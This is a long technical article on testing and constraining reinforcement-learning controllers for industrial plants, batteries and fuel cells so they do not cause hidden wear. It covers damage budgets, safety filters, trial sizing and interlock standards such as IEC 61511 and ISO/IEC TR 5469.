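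Another active area is fuel-cell vehicles, where the controller divides the load between the fuel cell and a battery. *Health conscious energy management for fuel cell vehicles* (2025) compares a learned strategy for a bus with a conventional version of the same algorithm, and reports 32% longer battery life, 15% longer fuel-cell life and 11% lower total operating costs. The cost figure is the most useful to an owner because it includes the energy used for gentler operation.

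Zeng, Du and Hu (2026), in *A Soft Actor-Critic-Based Energy Management Strategy for Fuel Cell Vehicles*, use a simple damage formula:

damage = k₁ · (time at low power) + k₂ · (time at high power) + k₃ · (total change in power)

The vehicle model matched a real vehicle's speed, power and hydrogen use with errors below 3%. The damage formula was not calibrated on ageing tests and is meant for comparing strategies rather than predicting lifetimes. It also omits starts and stops, a major cause of fuel-cell ageing, because the simulated fuel cell never switches off. If a designer reused the formula in a vehicle whose controller can switch the fuel cell on and off, the controller would receive no penalty for starting it.

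A similar choice arises with grid batteries. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to divide the work of steadying the grid's frequency between batteries, and compares it with two rules that ignore wear from cycling. Because the comparison uses accumulated reward, which includes the damage estimate, it can show that training worked but not that the estimate was right. Checking the estimate requires worn-out equipment, like the broken tools.

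### A damage budget as an extra state

Where equipment has to last a certain time, the designer can give the policy a budget and subtract the estimated damage at every step. If B(t) is the budget left at step t,

B(t+1) = B(t) − ĝ(y(t), a(t)), with B(t) ≥ 0 at every step

Damage never decreases, so the remaining budget B never rises, and if B is not negative at the end, it was never negative earlier. The limit on damage summed over years is therefore equivalent to a limit on B, which the controller can check at every step.

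The policy has to receive B along with the sensor readings. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a small example. An agent can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the task. The best plan is to go left until the budget is gone and then go right. A policy that receives only the agent's position cannot follow this plan, because its input is the same at every step. To be sure of staying within the budget, it has to go right at once and earn the least.

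Some actions commit the plant to later damage, as when starting a reactor batch makes it necessary to finish the batch. Castellano and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest budget k* with which each action is safe:

k*(s, a) = max over s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is any state that could follow and a′ is the action taken there. The maximum assumes the worst outcome, and the minimum assumes the gentlest response to it. The controller allows an action only if B is at least k*. The calculation needs to include every outcome that can occur, and in their version damage comes in whole units.

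Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, allow damage of any size. Their update is

z(t+1) = (z(t) − l(t)) / γ_l

where z is the remaining budget, l is the cost of the step and γ_l is a discount factor. Once z is negative, the policy pays a large fixed penalty at every step. Because the method changes only the training environment, it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. For irreversible damage, however, the designer should set γ_l to 1 and train over a finite period. With γ_l = 0.99 and five-minute steps, the remaining budget of an idle plant doubles in under six hours, as though the metal had healed.

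Sootla and colleagues also show that training with random starting budgets can produce one policy that works for a range of budgets. A plant engineer can then correct B after an inspection without retraining the policy.

Later work extends the idea in several directions:

- *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) varies the starting budget during training so that the policy overspends less while it learns.
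- *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies budgets to offline learning and allows several at once, so a plant could have one for fatigue and another for corrosion.
- *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) treats tasks that continue indefinitely, as most plants do.

### Spreading the budget over the years

A policy that looks ahead an hour has no reason to save budget for next year. It could spend ten years' allowance in one and then have no permitted action left. A slower layer should therefore release the budget in instalments, for example every 90 days. It can also adjust the price of damage, here called λ, after each period:

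λ ← max(0, λ + η · (damage in the period − allowance))

If the plant accumulates more damage than its budget allows in one period, the penalty on damage, λ, rises in the next. The policy needs λ as an input, and needs to be trained on a range of λ values, so that it can respond to the change without retraining.

Requate and colleagues use such a slower layer for wind turbines, with conventional optimization instead of learning. Their planner divides a turbine's fatigue budget among wind conditions, and a supervisory layer that acts every ten minutes to every few days passes the resulting setpoints to the turbine's fast controller. In their example, a 7.5 MW turbine in the middle of a nine-turbine farm reduces its power when turbulence from its neighbors causes a lot of damage for little energy. Cutting annual damage from 5% to 4% extends a turbine's life from 20 years (1/0.05) to 25 (1/0.04).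 The planner produces several combinations of lifetime and output, and the owner chooses among them by economic value.

The idea of life-extending control dates from 1991, but long-term evidence is scarce. Requate and colleagues note that tests of three earlier controllers with online fatigue estimates lasted at most ten minutes. They call their own lifetime gains potential values that need validation, because their method assumes that existing damage does not change how fast new damage accumulates. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Service life management* page, operators who rely on fatigue-reducing control also have to monitor the loads to confirm the fatigue models.

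### A budget after 90 days

Suppose a new machine should last 15 years. Its damage allowance for the first 90 days is 90/5,479, or 1.64% of its life, but the soft sensor's estimate is 2.5%. At that rate the machine lasts 90/0.025 = 3,600 days, or 9.9 years. If the estimate could be wrong by 30% either way, the projected life is between 7.6 and 14.1 years.

| True damage in 90 days | Projected life | Cut in damage rate needed to reach 15 years |
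|---|---|---|
| 1.75% (30% below the estimate) | 14.1 years | 6% |
| 2.5% (as estimated) | 9.9 years | 34% |
| 3.25% (30% above the estimate) | 7.6 years | 49% |

The whole range is below 15 years, so the designer should reduce the damage rate whichever figure is right. The machine would last 15 years only if the true damage were at least 34% below the estimate.

If the true figure is 14.1 years, a small correction is enough. The designer can leave the policy running and either raise the penalty for damage slightly or cut the weekly quota by a few starts. The owner might also accept the loss of 11 months if the energy savings are worth more.

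If it is 7.6 years, the damage rate has to fall by about half, and fine-tuning is unlikely to achieve that. The designer should switch back to the old controller, if it is known to be gentler, or restrict the policy to a much narrower range until an inspection.

The designer cannot tell from the estimate which case applies, so the choice depends on the consequences of being wrong. If the true life was 14.1 years, halving the damage rate would extend the machine's projected life to about 28 years, and the owner would lose some savings for a few months until an inspection allowed the policy to resume. If the true life was 7.6 years, leaving the policy alone would permanently use up an extra 1.6% of the machine's life every 90 days. The designer should therefore act on the 7.6 years for equipment that is dangerous or expensive to replace, though it is reasonable to act on the 9.9 years for a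 cheap pump.

If the error is in the damage formula, an inspection can narrow the range, but more operating data will not. After 90 days, the inspection would have to distinguish 1.75% damage from 3.25%. After a year, the gap is about 6 percentage points, which more methods can detect.

### A filter on the policy's actions

A safety filter changes an action after the policy has chosen it and before it reaches the equipment. Engineers can test the filter separately and add it to an existing policy without retraining.

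Durkin and colleagues built a filter for a simulated polymer reactor. Every half hour, the policy adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The reaction gives off heat and can run away at about 365 K, only 10 to 15 K above its normal temperature. Durkin and colleagues trained the policies offline on simulated runs in which conventional controllers, some badly tuned, operated the reactor.

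For each state s and action a, a neural network predicts the cost

c = |error in polymer concentration| + |error in temperature|

and the filter moves the action in the direction that lowers it:

a ← a − η · (slope of the predicted cost with respect to a)

The network's structure makes the predicted cost a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the action, so small downhill steps lead towards the lowest predicted cost without getting stuck in a local dip. This restriction raised the average prediction error to 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network, but the convex network's corrections reduced the real cost more steadily. The two networks' corrections often differed even in whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. For a filter, predicting the right slope matters more than predicting the right cost, so a designer should test the filter by its effect on the plant rather than by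 its prediction error.

The scores below are averages over three tasks, on a scale where 0 is the worst run of the conventional controllers and 100 is the best.

| Policy | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the conventional controllers | 39.5 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The filter greatly improved a weak policy and hardly changed a good one. During start-up, it slightly lowered the good policy's average score, from 98.6 to 96.7, but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, which is a good tradeoff for a safety device.

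The filter protects only the two quantities in its cost function. With the imitating policy, the filter made the initiator feed rise faster and the reactor's temperature change more sharply at first. Sharper temperature changes can add to fatigue in the vessel, but the cost function has no term for fatigue, so the filter could shorten the reactor's life while improving its own score. Similarly, a filter on the tank's temperature would allow all 144 daily pump starts.

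Durkin and colleagues note that the cost could also include limits on pressure, flow and temperature. A designer should add ĝ, with its uncertainty margin, for each kind of hidden damage. Even then, a downhill step only lowers the predicted cost and does not guarantee that it falls below any threshold, so the plant still needs its interlocks.

### MPC or a simple rule instead

None of these methods requires a learned policy. A model predictive controller can include the same ĝ in its objective or constraints, and an engineer can read the plan it produces. *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines* (2026), a review, cites a controller that counts fatigue cycles as they occur and takes stress history into account. *Health-aware energy management for multiple stack hydrogen fuel cell and battery hybrid systems* (Shi, Aarsnes and colleagues, 2023) uses explicit optimization to reduce both fuel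 cost and wear, controlling each fuel-cell stack individually.

MPC is also a strong alternative on performance. Durkin and colleagues mention a polyethylene producer that cut the time to switch between products by 25% to 50% and raised throughput by 7% when it combined MPC with real-time optimization.

Model predictive control (MPC) needs a model that is accurate and fast enough to optimize with at every step. Bloor and colleagues describe how MPC struggles with on/off choices, uncertainty and strongly nonlinear processes, which is where a learned policy has most to offer. MPC can also miss the same damage that a learned policy misses. For example, *Predictive Energy Management for Hybrid Powertrains* (2026) describes a predictive controller that minimizes battery power as a proxy for battery ageing. A controller that plans only a few hours ahead also needs a penalty on damage, or a share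 of the total damage budget, to account for the years after that.

The two approaches can also work together. Bloor and colleagues describe a design by Zhang and Li in which a learned agent updates the MPC model as a catalyst loses activity, while MPC still chooses the actions.

A simple rule is often the best starting point. In the battery study by Yuan and colleagues, batteries lasted longer under a three-stage rule than under the average learned policy. A rule needs no training, and an engineer can work out everything it will do. However, it wastes some energy because it treats different conditions alike.

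The designer should tune the rule, the MPC controller and the learned policy so that each causes the same estimated damage, then compare their energy use or output. Otherwise the controller that wears out the equipment fastest may appear to be the most efficient. A learned policy is worth its extra testing only if it outperforms the other two by more than the error in the damage estimate could explain.

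### Matching the choices to the causes

| Why the limits can hide damage | Choices that address it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Different damage behind the same readings | A limit set for the most damaged part; a soft sensor with an additional measurement | No available measurement distinguishes the parts |
| Running at the limit | A tighter limit; a price on damage | The damage rate near the limit is wrong |
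| A limit on each moment when damage is a sum | A damage budget in the state; weekly quotas for starts and valve travel | The policy spends the budget too early |
| Damage that moves to something without a limit | A limit, price or budget for every kind of damage; a filter that includes them all | The designer's list is incomplete |
| A link that held only under the old conditions | Uncertainty margins; a second estimator for checking; a rule or MPC controller that stays within known conditions | All the estimators share the same error |
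| Discounting | A charge in the step that does the damage; an undiscounted budget released in instalments | Damage today speeds up damage later |

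## Testing a controller before it takes over

The designs in the previous section rely on damage estimates that may be wrong, so operators have to test a controller before giving it control of the equipment. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) describes the usual industrial sequence as training in a digital twin (a simulator matched to a particular plant), extensive validation, limited learning on the plant and continuous monitoring. Careful projects such as the one at ENEOS Materials add an engineering review and a period in which the controller's output is used only as advice.

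These stages are good at catching controllers that break limits, but most are poor at catching hidden damage because the policy's actions don't reach any equipment until late in the sequence.

| Stage | What it can show about limits | What it can show about hidden damage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator tests | Whether the policy keeps the limits in simulated conditions, including rare ones | What a damage formula predicts; nothing without one |
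| Evaluation on recorded data | Likely readings where the old controller acted similarly | Nothing, unless the records include damage |
| Engineering review | Actions that conflict with operating procedures | Kinds of wear that the reviewers recognize |
| Shadow mode | Whether the commands stay in range on live data | Nothing measurable |
| Advisory mode | Readings after the actions that operators accept | Some wear, mixed with that from the operators' own actions |
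| Limited closed-loop trial | Readings under the policy's control, in the conditions of the trial | Fast damage; slow damage only with precise measurement |
| Wider use | Rare violations | Slow damage and failures, if someone inspects and counts |

### Simulator tests

A simulator computes the plant's next state from its current state and the action, then computes the readings from the state. If none of its equations contains the damage D, then D keeps its starting value in every run under every policy, so more runs can't show which policy causes less damage.

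If a simulator doesn't model damage, an engineer can estimate it after the run by counting a pump's simulated starts or putting the simulated temperatures into a damage formula. Either method adds a damage model, and the estimate is only as good as that model.

Leaving one equation out of a simulator can hide most of the damage, as the battery study by Yuan and colleagues shows. Over the cell's life under constant-current constant-voltage (CC-CV) charging, growth of the film on the graphite removed only 0.038 Ah of capacity, less than 1% of the cell's 5 Ah, and plating caused most of the remaining loss. A simulator that modeled film growth but not plating would have shown an almost new cell when their simulated cell had worn out.

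A digital twin can also check actions while the plant is running. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for data center cooling. Several policies propose actions, and the twin simulates each one. If an action would break a limit, the system replaces it with the nearest safe one. The system then picks the best candidate, which an expert can review before it goes to the plant.

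Zhang and colleagues calibrated their digital twin on records from a real data center. Its average errors ranged from 0.5% to 2.9% for six quantities, all temperatures, cooling load or power. In tests on the twin, not the data center itself, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than a rule-based controller and kept the air entering the servers within its temperature and humidity limits throughout.

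The pre-check is a sensible safeguard for temperature and humidity, but it cannot reject an action for causing wear. The best policy chose colder chilled water, which reduced the pumps' power use but increased the chillers'. Zhang and colleagues say the effects of such choices on individual components need further investigation.

The design includes refitting the twin to new sensor data so that it follows ageing equipment, and the fitted values can also give some warning of damage. If an exchanger's fitted heat transfer falls month after month, the exchanger is probably fouling. Someone has to keep and plot the fitted values to see this, because the refitted twin's predictions stay accurate while the equipment deteriorates.

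*LC-Opt*, the liquid-cooling benchmark based on the Frontier supercomputer, sets out a plan with four phases:

1. Train and test policies in the simulator, and develop rules that block unsafe actions.
2. Test the simulator and the policies on a small physical cooling rig.
3. Run a policy in shadow mode in a real data center.
4. Let it control a non-critical part of the cooling under supervision.

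When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only the first phase had begun. In a simulated system with five cabinets, the best policy kept server temperatures in the desired range 95.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a rule-based controller. It also cut the cooling towers' average power from 237 to 207 kW. The rewards depend only on power and temperature, so these results don't measure wear. Pumps and valves could first wear out on the rig, and inspecting its parts before and after the tests would add little to the cost.

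### Evaluation on recorded data

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do, using records made under an old one. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

estimate = (1/M) · Σ w(m) · G(m)

Here M is the number of recorded runs and G(m) is the total reward of run m. For each step of run m, the engineer divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old controller's probability of choosing it. The weight w(m) is the product of these ratios.

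In the earlier illustration, operators kept a part at 75 °C for 95% of the time and at 90 °C for 5%, while a new policy always chooses 90 °C. If we assume for simplicity that the operators chose independently at each step, all three steps of a three-step run are at 90 °C once in 8,000 runs on average (0.05³). Such a run has a weight of 8,000, and all other runs have a weight of zero. Three and a half months of five-minute data contain about 10,000 three-step runs, so the whole estimate would depend on one or two of them. For runs of an hour, the chance of a match is about one in four quadrillion.

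Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic, so they always take the same action in the same state. The weight is then zero whenever the new policy would take a different action. The method also assumes that the plant hasn't changed since the records were made, which is false for ageing equipment. Bloor and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation needs more development before process engineers can use it reliably.

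Other methods fit a model to the records and can produce an estimate for any policy, but the estimate is an extrapolation where there are few records. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) tested this by mixing records from the policy under evaluation with records from a very different policy. Most methods did worse as the share of records from the policy under evaluation fell.

Cautious operators produce this kind of thin record because they rarely run the plant at its limits, and probably not for long when they do. Their logs may include the readings from an hour at 90 °C without showing what a year at that temperature does to the metal. Better coverage alone would not solve the problem, because the method can only reweight recorded outcomes, and plant logs rarely include damage.

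Operators can improve a plant's records in advance by deliberately varying how it runs. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies which policy should collect the data, mainly for recommender systems. It explains that concentrating on high-reward actions makes the estimate of a later policy's performance less noisy, but may leave out actions that the later policy would take. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found in simulated buildings that offline training needs some records of less than optimal operation. The study produced these by adding random noise to a controller's actions.

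Brief random changes like these won't reveal wear, because the plant has to hold each condition until an inspection can detect a difference, which can take months.

### Engineering review

Reviewers can catch kinds of wear that no simulator includes, provided they know what the policy does. A motor specialist who learns that a policy would start a motor 144 times a day can object without a damage model. The most useful material for a review is therefore a summary of a simulated year that shows how often each machine started, how far each valve travelled and how much time was spent near each limit.

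Simplified copies of a policy are of limited help in reviewing it. *LC-Opt* includes decision trees that imitate its learned policies. The tree for the cooling towers reproduces the policy's actions closely, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match), but it has 848 end points, too many to read through. The tree for the valves that divide coolant among the servers has an R² of only 0.74, so a reviewer would partly be judging behavior that differs from the policy's.

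### Shadow mode and advisory mode

In shadow mode, the new controller receives live readings and computes actions, but the old controller keeps running the plant. The damage during the test is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(x(t), a_old(t))

and the new policy's action does not appear in the equation. An inspection at the end would find the same damage whether the new policy was gentle or ruinous, however long the test ran and however precise the inspection was.

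An engineer can apply a damage formula to the log of recommended actions, but the result can be misleading because the policy is responding to a plant that it doesn't control. Suppose the policy for the tank's pump recommends switching the pump off whenever it is running and on whenever it is off. While the old loop runs the pump for hours at a time, the new policy recommends "off" every five minutes, so the log shows no cycling. If the same policy controlled the plant, it would start the pump 144 times a day.

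One remedy is to periodically copy the live plant's state into a simulator and let the policy run the simulated plant from there for a few hours. This would expose the cycling, but it is still a simulator test.

Shadow mode is still worth doing because it shows how the policy handles missing readings and faulty sensors, and whether its commands stay in the permitted range in real weather. It can't show that the plant's readings would have stayed within their limits under the policy, because those readings also depend on the old controller's actions. The *LC-Opt* plan describes this phase as a way to verify performance on real data without risk, which overstates what shadow mode can show.

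In advisory mode, some of the policy's actions reach the equipment and can damage it. But operators choose which ones, and they are likely to reject unfamiliar moves, including those whose effect on the equipment is least known. They also can't enter commands as often as a controller can. Nobody would type in 144 pump starts a day, so a policy that calls for that many could spend six months in advisory mode and start the pumps that often only after taking control. Any wear found at the end comes from the policy and operators together, so it may not match the wear the policy would cause on its own.

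When damage is hidden, the most valuable result of this stage is a list of the recommendations that operators rejected, with their reasons. If an operator rejects one because it is hard on a valve, the engineers learn about a limit that nobody had written down.

### How long a closed-loop trial has to run

A closed-loop trial is the first stage in which equipment wears as it would under the policy alone. It has to last until the difference in damage between the two controllers is large compared with the measurement error.

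Two simulated batteries lost 20% of their capacity, one in 902 equivalent full cycles under CC-CV charging and the other in 679 under the worst learned policy. If capacity falls at a steady rate, they lose 20/902 = 0.02217 and 20/679 = 0.02946 percentage points per cycle. A trial on real cells would therefore need to detect a gap that grows by 0.00728 points per cycle.

Suppose that each capacity test has a standard error of 0.5 points. Each cell needs a test at the start and another at the end, so a comparison of two cells involves four tests, and the gap has a standard error of 0.5 × √4 = 1 point. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the trial's *power*). Meeting it takes a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, so the number of cycles needed is

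n = 2.8 · 2σ / (Δ · √m)

where σ is the standard error of one test, Δ is the growth of the gap per cycle and m is the number of cells in each arm of the trial. One cell per arm needs 2.8/0.00728, or about 385 cycles. Sixteen cells per arm need about 96.

After 35 cycles, or five weeks of one full charge a day, the gap is only 0.25 points. A trial with one cell per arm would detect it about 6% of the time, barely above the trial's false-positive rate. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 120 cells per arm.

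Laboratories can shorten the wait by cycling cells around the clock. At about three hours per cycle, as in the simulated test, 385 equivalent full cycles take roughly two months, while a car that uses 60% of its battery every day needs 21 months to complete the same number.

The calculation so far assumes that cells treated identically age identically. Bartholdsson Frenander and Thiringer (2024), in *Analysis of the number of replicates required for Li-ion battery degradation testing*, found that commercial cells typically varied by about 10% of the capacity lost, and concluded that a test needs at least four cells. If that 10% is a standard deviation, the spread between cells grows along with the gap, so running more cycles can't make up for testing too few cells.

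| Cells per arm | Cycles needed with test error only | Cycles needed with a 10% spread between cells as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | Never reaches 80% power |
| 4 | 192 | 273 |
| 16 | 96 | 103 |

With one cell per arm, statistical power levels off at about 50% however long the trial runs. *Estimation of Li-Ion Degradation Test Sample Sizes Required to Understand Cell-to-Cell Variability* (Dechent, Greenbank and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter requirement, reliably estimating the variation between cells. That takes 9 to 13 cells per test condition, depending on the ageing model, while most published studies use one to three.

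If the spread were the same, two identically charged cells that had each lost about 1 point would typically differ by about as much as the learned policy and CC-CV charging did in Wei and colleagues' 100-cycle test.

Slow damage to plant equipment can take even longer to detect. Suppose a policy doubles a pipe's corrosion rate from 0.1 to 0.2 mm a year, and each thickness measurement has a standard error of 0.2 mm. The formula gives a detection time of 11 years with one measuring point on each of two comparable pipes, and a little over two years with 25 points on each. In a 35-day run, like the first one at ENEOS Materials, the difference in metal lost would be 0.01 mm.

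### When the fade accelerates

Many batteries lose capacity slowly for most of their life and then quickly. Engineers call the bend in the capacity curve a *knee*. *Battery Capacity Knee-Onset Identification and Early Prediction Using Degradation Curvature* (2023) describes a dataset of 169 lithium iron phosphate cells that all had a knee before the end of the test, and attributes the knees to lithium plating. Three of the five datasets that Dechent and colleagues used also show rapid capacity loss late in life.

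The table below keeps the lifetimes of 902 and 679 cycles and the same test error, assumes no spread between cells, and changes the shape of the fade. In the smooth case, the loss grows with the square of the number of cycles. In the sudden case, both cells lose 0.015 points per cycle before a knee and 0.1 points per cycle after it, so the knees are at about cycles 826 and 564, respectively.

| | Steady fade | Smooth acceleration | Sudden knee |
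|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after 35 cycles (points) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Cycles needed, one cell per arm | 385 | 386 | 596 |
| Cycles needed, 16 cells per arm | 96 | 193 | 572 |

With smooth acceleration, the result for one cell per arm happens to be almost unchanged for these numbers, but a trial with 16 cells per arm takes twice as long. With a sudden knee, extra cells save almost no time, because both arms have the same capacity until cycle 564 and capacity tests can't separate them before then.

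Attia, Bills and colleagues (2022), in *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories*, describe several ways this can happen. In a "hidden" trajectory, a slow process determines the measured capacity while another grows faster and eventually overtakes it. In a "threshold" trajectory, capacity drops once some internal quantity reaches a critical level. They warn that two batteries with the same state of health can have entirely different remaining lives.

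Capacity fade can also slow down, because the film on the graphite hinders its own growth. Early losses then make a charger look more harmful than it is. A trial that measures damage by capacity loss therefore has to run past the point where a knee is likely.

### What an absence of failures shows

Some trials have no damage measurements, only the observation that nothing broke. If failures occur randomly at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in time T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After time T without failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 3/T. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

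Two sites that each run for three months without a failure provide half a site-year of data, so the failure rate could still be as high as 3/0.5 = 6 per site-year. The building trials by Luo and colleagues lasted that long, but their learned controller ran only on alternate days, which would double this upper limit to 12. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten site-years takes 30 site-years without a failure.

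Even the rule of three's limit is too optimistic for wear. The rule applies to sudden failures that occur at a constant rate, whereas wear failures depend on damage that builds up over time. For example, a new motor expected to burn out after 347 days is very unlikely to fail in the first three months.

Running the policy on more chargers produces evidence faster. Four hundred chargers running for three months provide 100 charger-years of data. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03 per charger-year. Including old equipment also helps, because parts near the end of their life will fail sooner if the policy is hard on them.

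### Trials that detect damage sooner

Accelerated ageing tests raise a stress so that years of damage happen in weeks. If each start uses up 1/50,000 of the pump motor's life, a test bench that starts a spare motor every two minutes wears it out in 69 days. The test may underestimate the motor's life in normal use, because the windings have little time to cool between starts.

The extra stress in an accelerated test has to speed up the damage that matters. Heat speeds up film growth in a battery but makes plating less likely, so a test on hot cells could favor the charger that plates the most lithium in winter. Bench tests that compare two policies should also replay the currents or temperatures each one produces, because a standard test cycle would hide the differences between them. *Statistical methodology for predicting the life of lithium-ion cells* (2008) presents a method for estimating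 average cell life, with uncertainty bounds, from accelerated tests. The method uses one model for average ageing and another for the differences between cells.

More precise measurements can shorten battery life tests. A cell's *coulombic efficiency* is the charge it delivers in a cycle divided by the charge put in, and the shortfall from 1 reflects side reactions that also age the cell. The physicist Jeff Dahn's lecture *How can one tell if a lithium-ion battery will last* notes that a realistic life test of a car battery should take a decade or more, whereas precise efficiency measurements can predict relative lifetimes within weeks. The thesis *Studies of the Lifetime and Degradation of Li-Ion Cells* found that this works even for cells that lose little capacity until they suddenly fail, where capacity tests do worst. Sandia National Laboratories has used a related technique to detect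 signs of lithium plating at high charging rates.

Such measurements rank cells without giving their lifetimes, which is enough to choose between two chargers. However, the thesis compared electrolyte additives rather than charging policies, so a developer should check the ranking by ageing a few cells from each arm to end of life.

Where a plant has several similar machines, it can randomly assign some to the policy and the rest to the old controller, and run both groups at the same time. Each machine's wear then comes from one controller, unlike in a trial that alternates by day. Pairing machines that share weather and load reduces the noise. If shared conditions explain three quarters of the variation in wear, the trial needs only a quarter as many machines. The plant has to prevent either group from shifting work to the other, because a policy that rests its chiller may force the neighboring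 one to run harder.

Each machine also needs a damage measurement before the trial. Without one, the final inspection mostly shows damage from earlier years. Repeating the measurements is often cheaper than running a longer trial. In the battery example with steady fade and one cell per arm, averaging four capacity tests at the start and four at the end shortens the trial from 385 cycles to 192, if the measurement errors are independent. Subtracting the first result from the last removes a constant instrument error but not drift.

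Finally, engineers can search deliberately for damaging operation that the limits permit:

maximize Σ ĝ(y(t), a(t)) subject to y(t) ≤ y_max at every step

Engineers can run this search in a simulator in two ways. They can search over actions, which shows how much damage the limits allow any controller to do. For the tank, this would quickly find the 144 starts a day, 36 times as many as under the old loop. They can also fix the policy and search over weather, loads and sensor errors, which shows how much damage that policy can do. If no damage formula exists, the search can maximize a simple measure, such as the number of starts or valve travel.

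If the policy never exceeds twice the old controller's number of starts, even in the worst conditions found, its learned behavior is preventing most of the wear that the limits would allow. Retraining could remove that protection, so each new version needs a new search. A search that finds no damaging pattern is weak evidence that the policy is safe, because a better search might find one. When a search does find a damaging pattern, engineers can replay it on a test bench and compare the wear on real parts with the formula's prediction.

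## Safety systems, standards and inspection in service

Even a long trial covers only a small part of a machine's life, so most of the evidence about wear comes after the controller is in service. Interlocks protect the plant from sudden danger but do not measure slow damage. Inspections can measure it if someone adjusts their schedule to the new controller.

### Why interlocks stay separate from the controller

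IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for chemical plants and refineries. IEC 61511 normally keeps the safety system apart from the ordinary controls. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives five reasons for this:

- A fault in the controls is less likely to disable the safety system too.
- Engineers can change and test the controls without affecting the safety system.
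- Engineers can validate and assess the safety system more easily.
- An intruder or a mistaken edit in the controls is less likely to alter the safety system.
- Engineers need less analysis to show that both systems are sound.

The second reason matters most for a learned policy. According to the 61508 Association, engineers already change control systems far more often than safety systems, and retraining adds to those changes. If the policy and the interlock shared a processor, engineers would have to check after each retraining that the interlock still worked.

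Many newer plants have less physical separation between the controls and the safety system than older ones. In some, the two share a network or an engineering workstation, and in a few they share the computer that decides when to trip. The 61508 Association accepts these designs with extra measures, such as separate teams and test procedures. Before adding a learned controller to one of these plants, the owner should check that no account can both update the policy and change the trip settings.

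### How the standards rate an interlock

IEC 61511 assigns an interlock a safety integrity level (SIL) based on its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when needed.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

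An interlock can fail without anyone noticing, for example if a valve that has stood open for a year sticks. Plants therefore run regular *proof tests*. For a single device, the average probability is roughly

PFD = λ · T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test and T is the time between tests. With one such failure per 100 years and a test every year, PFD is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. With a test every five years it is 0.025, which is only SIL 1. The standards thus deal carefully with hidden failures of the interlock itself, but have no similar calculation for hidden damage to the equipment it protects.

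A plant can credit its ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, unless it builds and manages that system to IEC 61511. So a learned policy that has stayed within every limit for years does not justify removing an interlock.

### Why a trip does not respond to slow damage

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". For the tank in the earlier sections, that event is overheating. The interlock compares the present temperature with 45 °C and does not total past exposure to heat, so the tank could spend ten years at 44 °C without tripping it.

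Some protective devices keep a short running total. Motor protection relays commonly estimate how hot the windings are from recent current, and can block further starts after too many in an hour. A relay that allowed four starts an hour would limit the policy that starts the tank's pump six times an hour. But it would allow 96 starts a day, which would wear out the motor in 521 days instead of 34 years.

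Slow damage can also make an interlock's rating misleading. Suppose that the tank overheats whenever the pump motor burns out, and that the interlock has a PFD of 0.005. Under the old controller, the motor fails every 34 years, so the motor and the interlock fail together about once in 6,800 years. Under the cycling policy, the motor fails every 347 days and the combined failure comes about once in 190 years. The interlock is as good as before, but the plant needs it 36 times as often. (Above one demand a year, IEC 61511 also switches to a different rating, based on dangerous failures per hour.)

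This calculation applies only where an interlock can act between the equipment failure and the accident. There was no such interval at Richmond and Anacortes, because the corroded pipe and the cracked exchanger released their contents when they burst. A trip after the burst can limit the release but not prevent it.

Emergency shutdowns, or trips, can also add to wear because they may cool hot equipment quickly. An engineer should therefore compare the number of trips before and after a change of controller, even if every trip worked correctly.

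### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by its relation to the safety function. Levels A and B cover AI inside a safety function or in its development. A plant controller normally belongs to one of the other two:

- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. One example is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act.
- Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because the two are sufficiently separate.

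Only Level D allows the AI to keep learning in service. The cycling policy belongs in Level C by the report's own example, because it makes the plant need its interlock 36 times as often just by wearing out motors. Wear can therefore affect whether a controller may keep learning, although the classification does not mention it. An owner might put a learned controller in Level D because no data link connects it to the interlocks.

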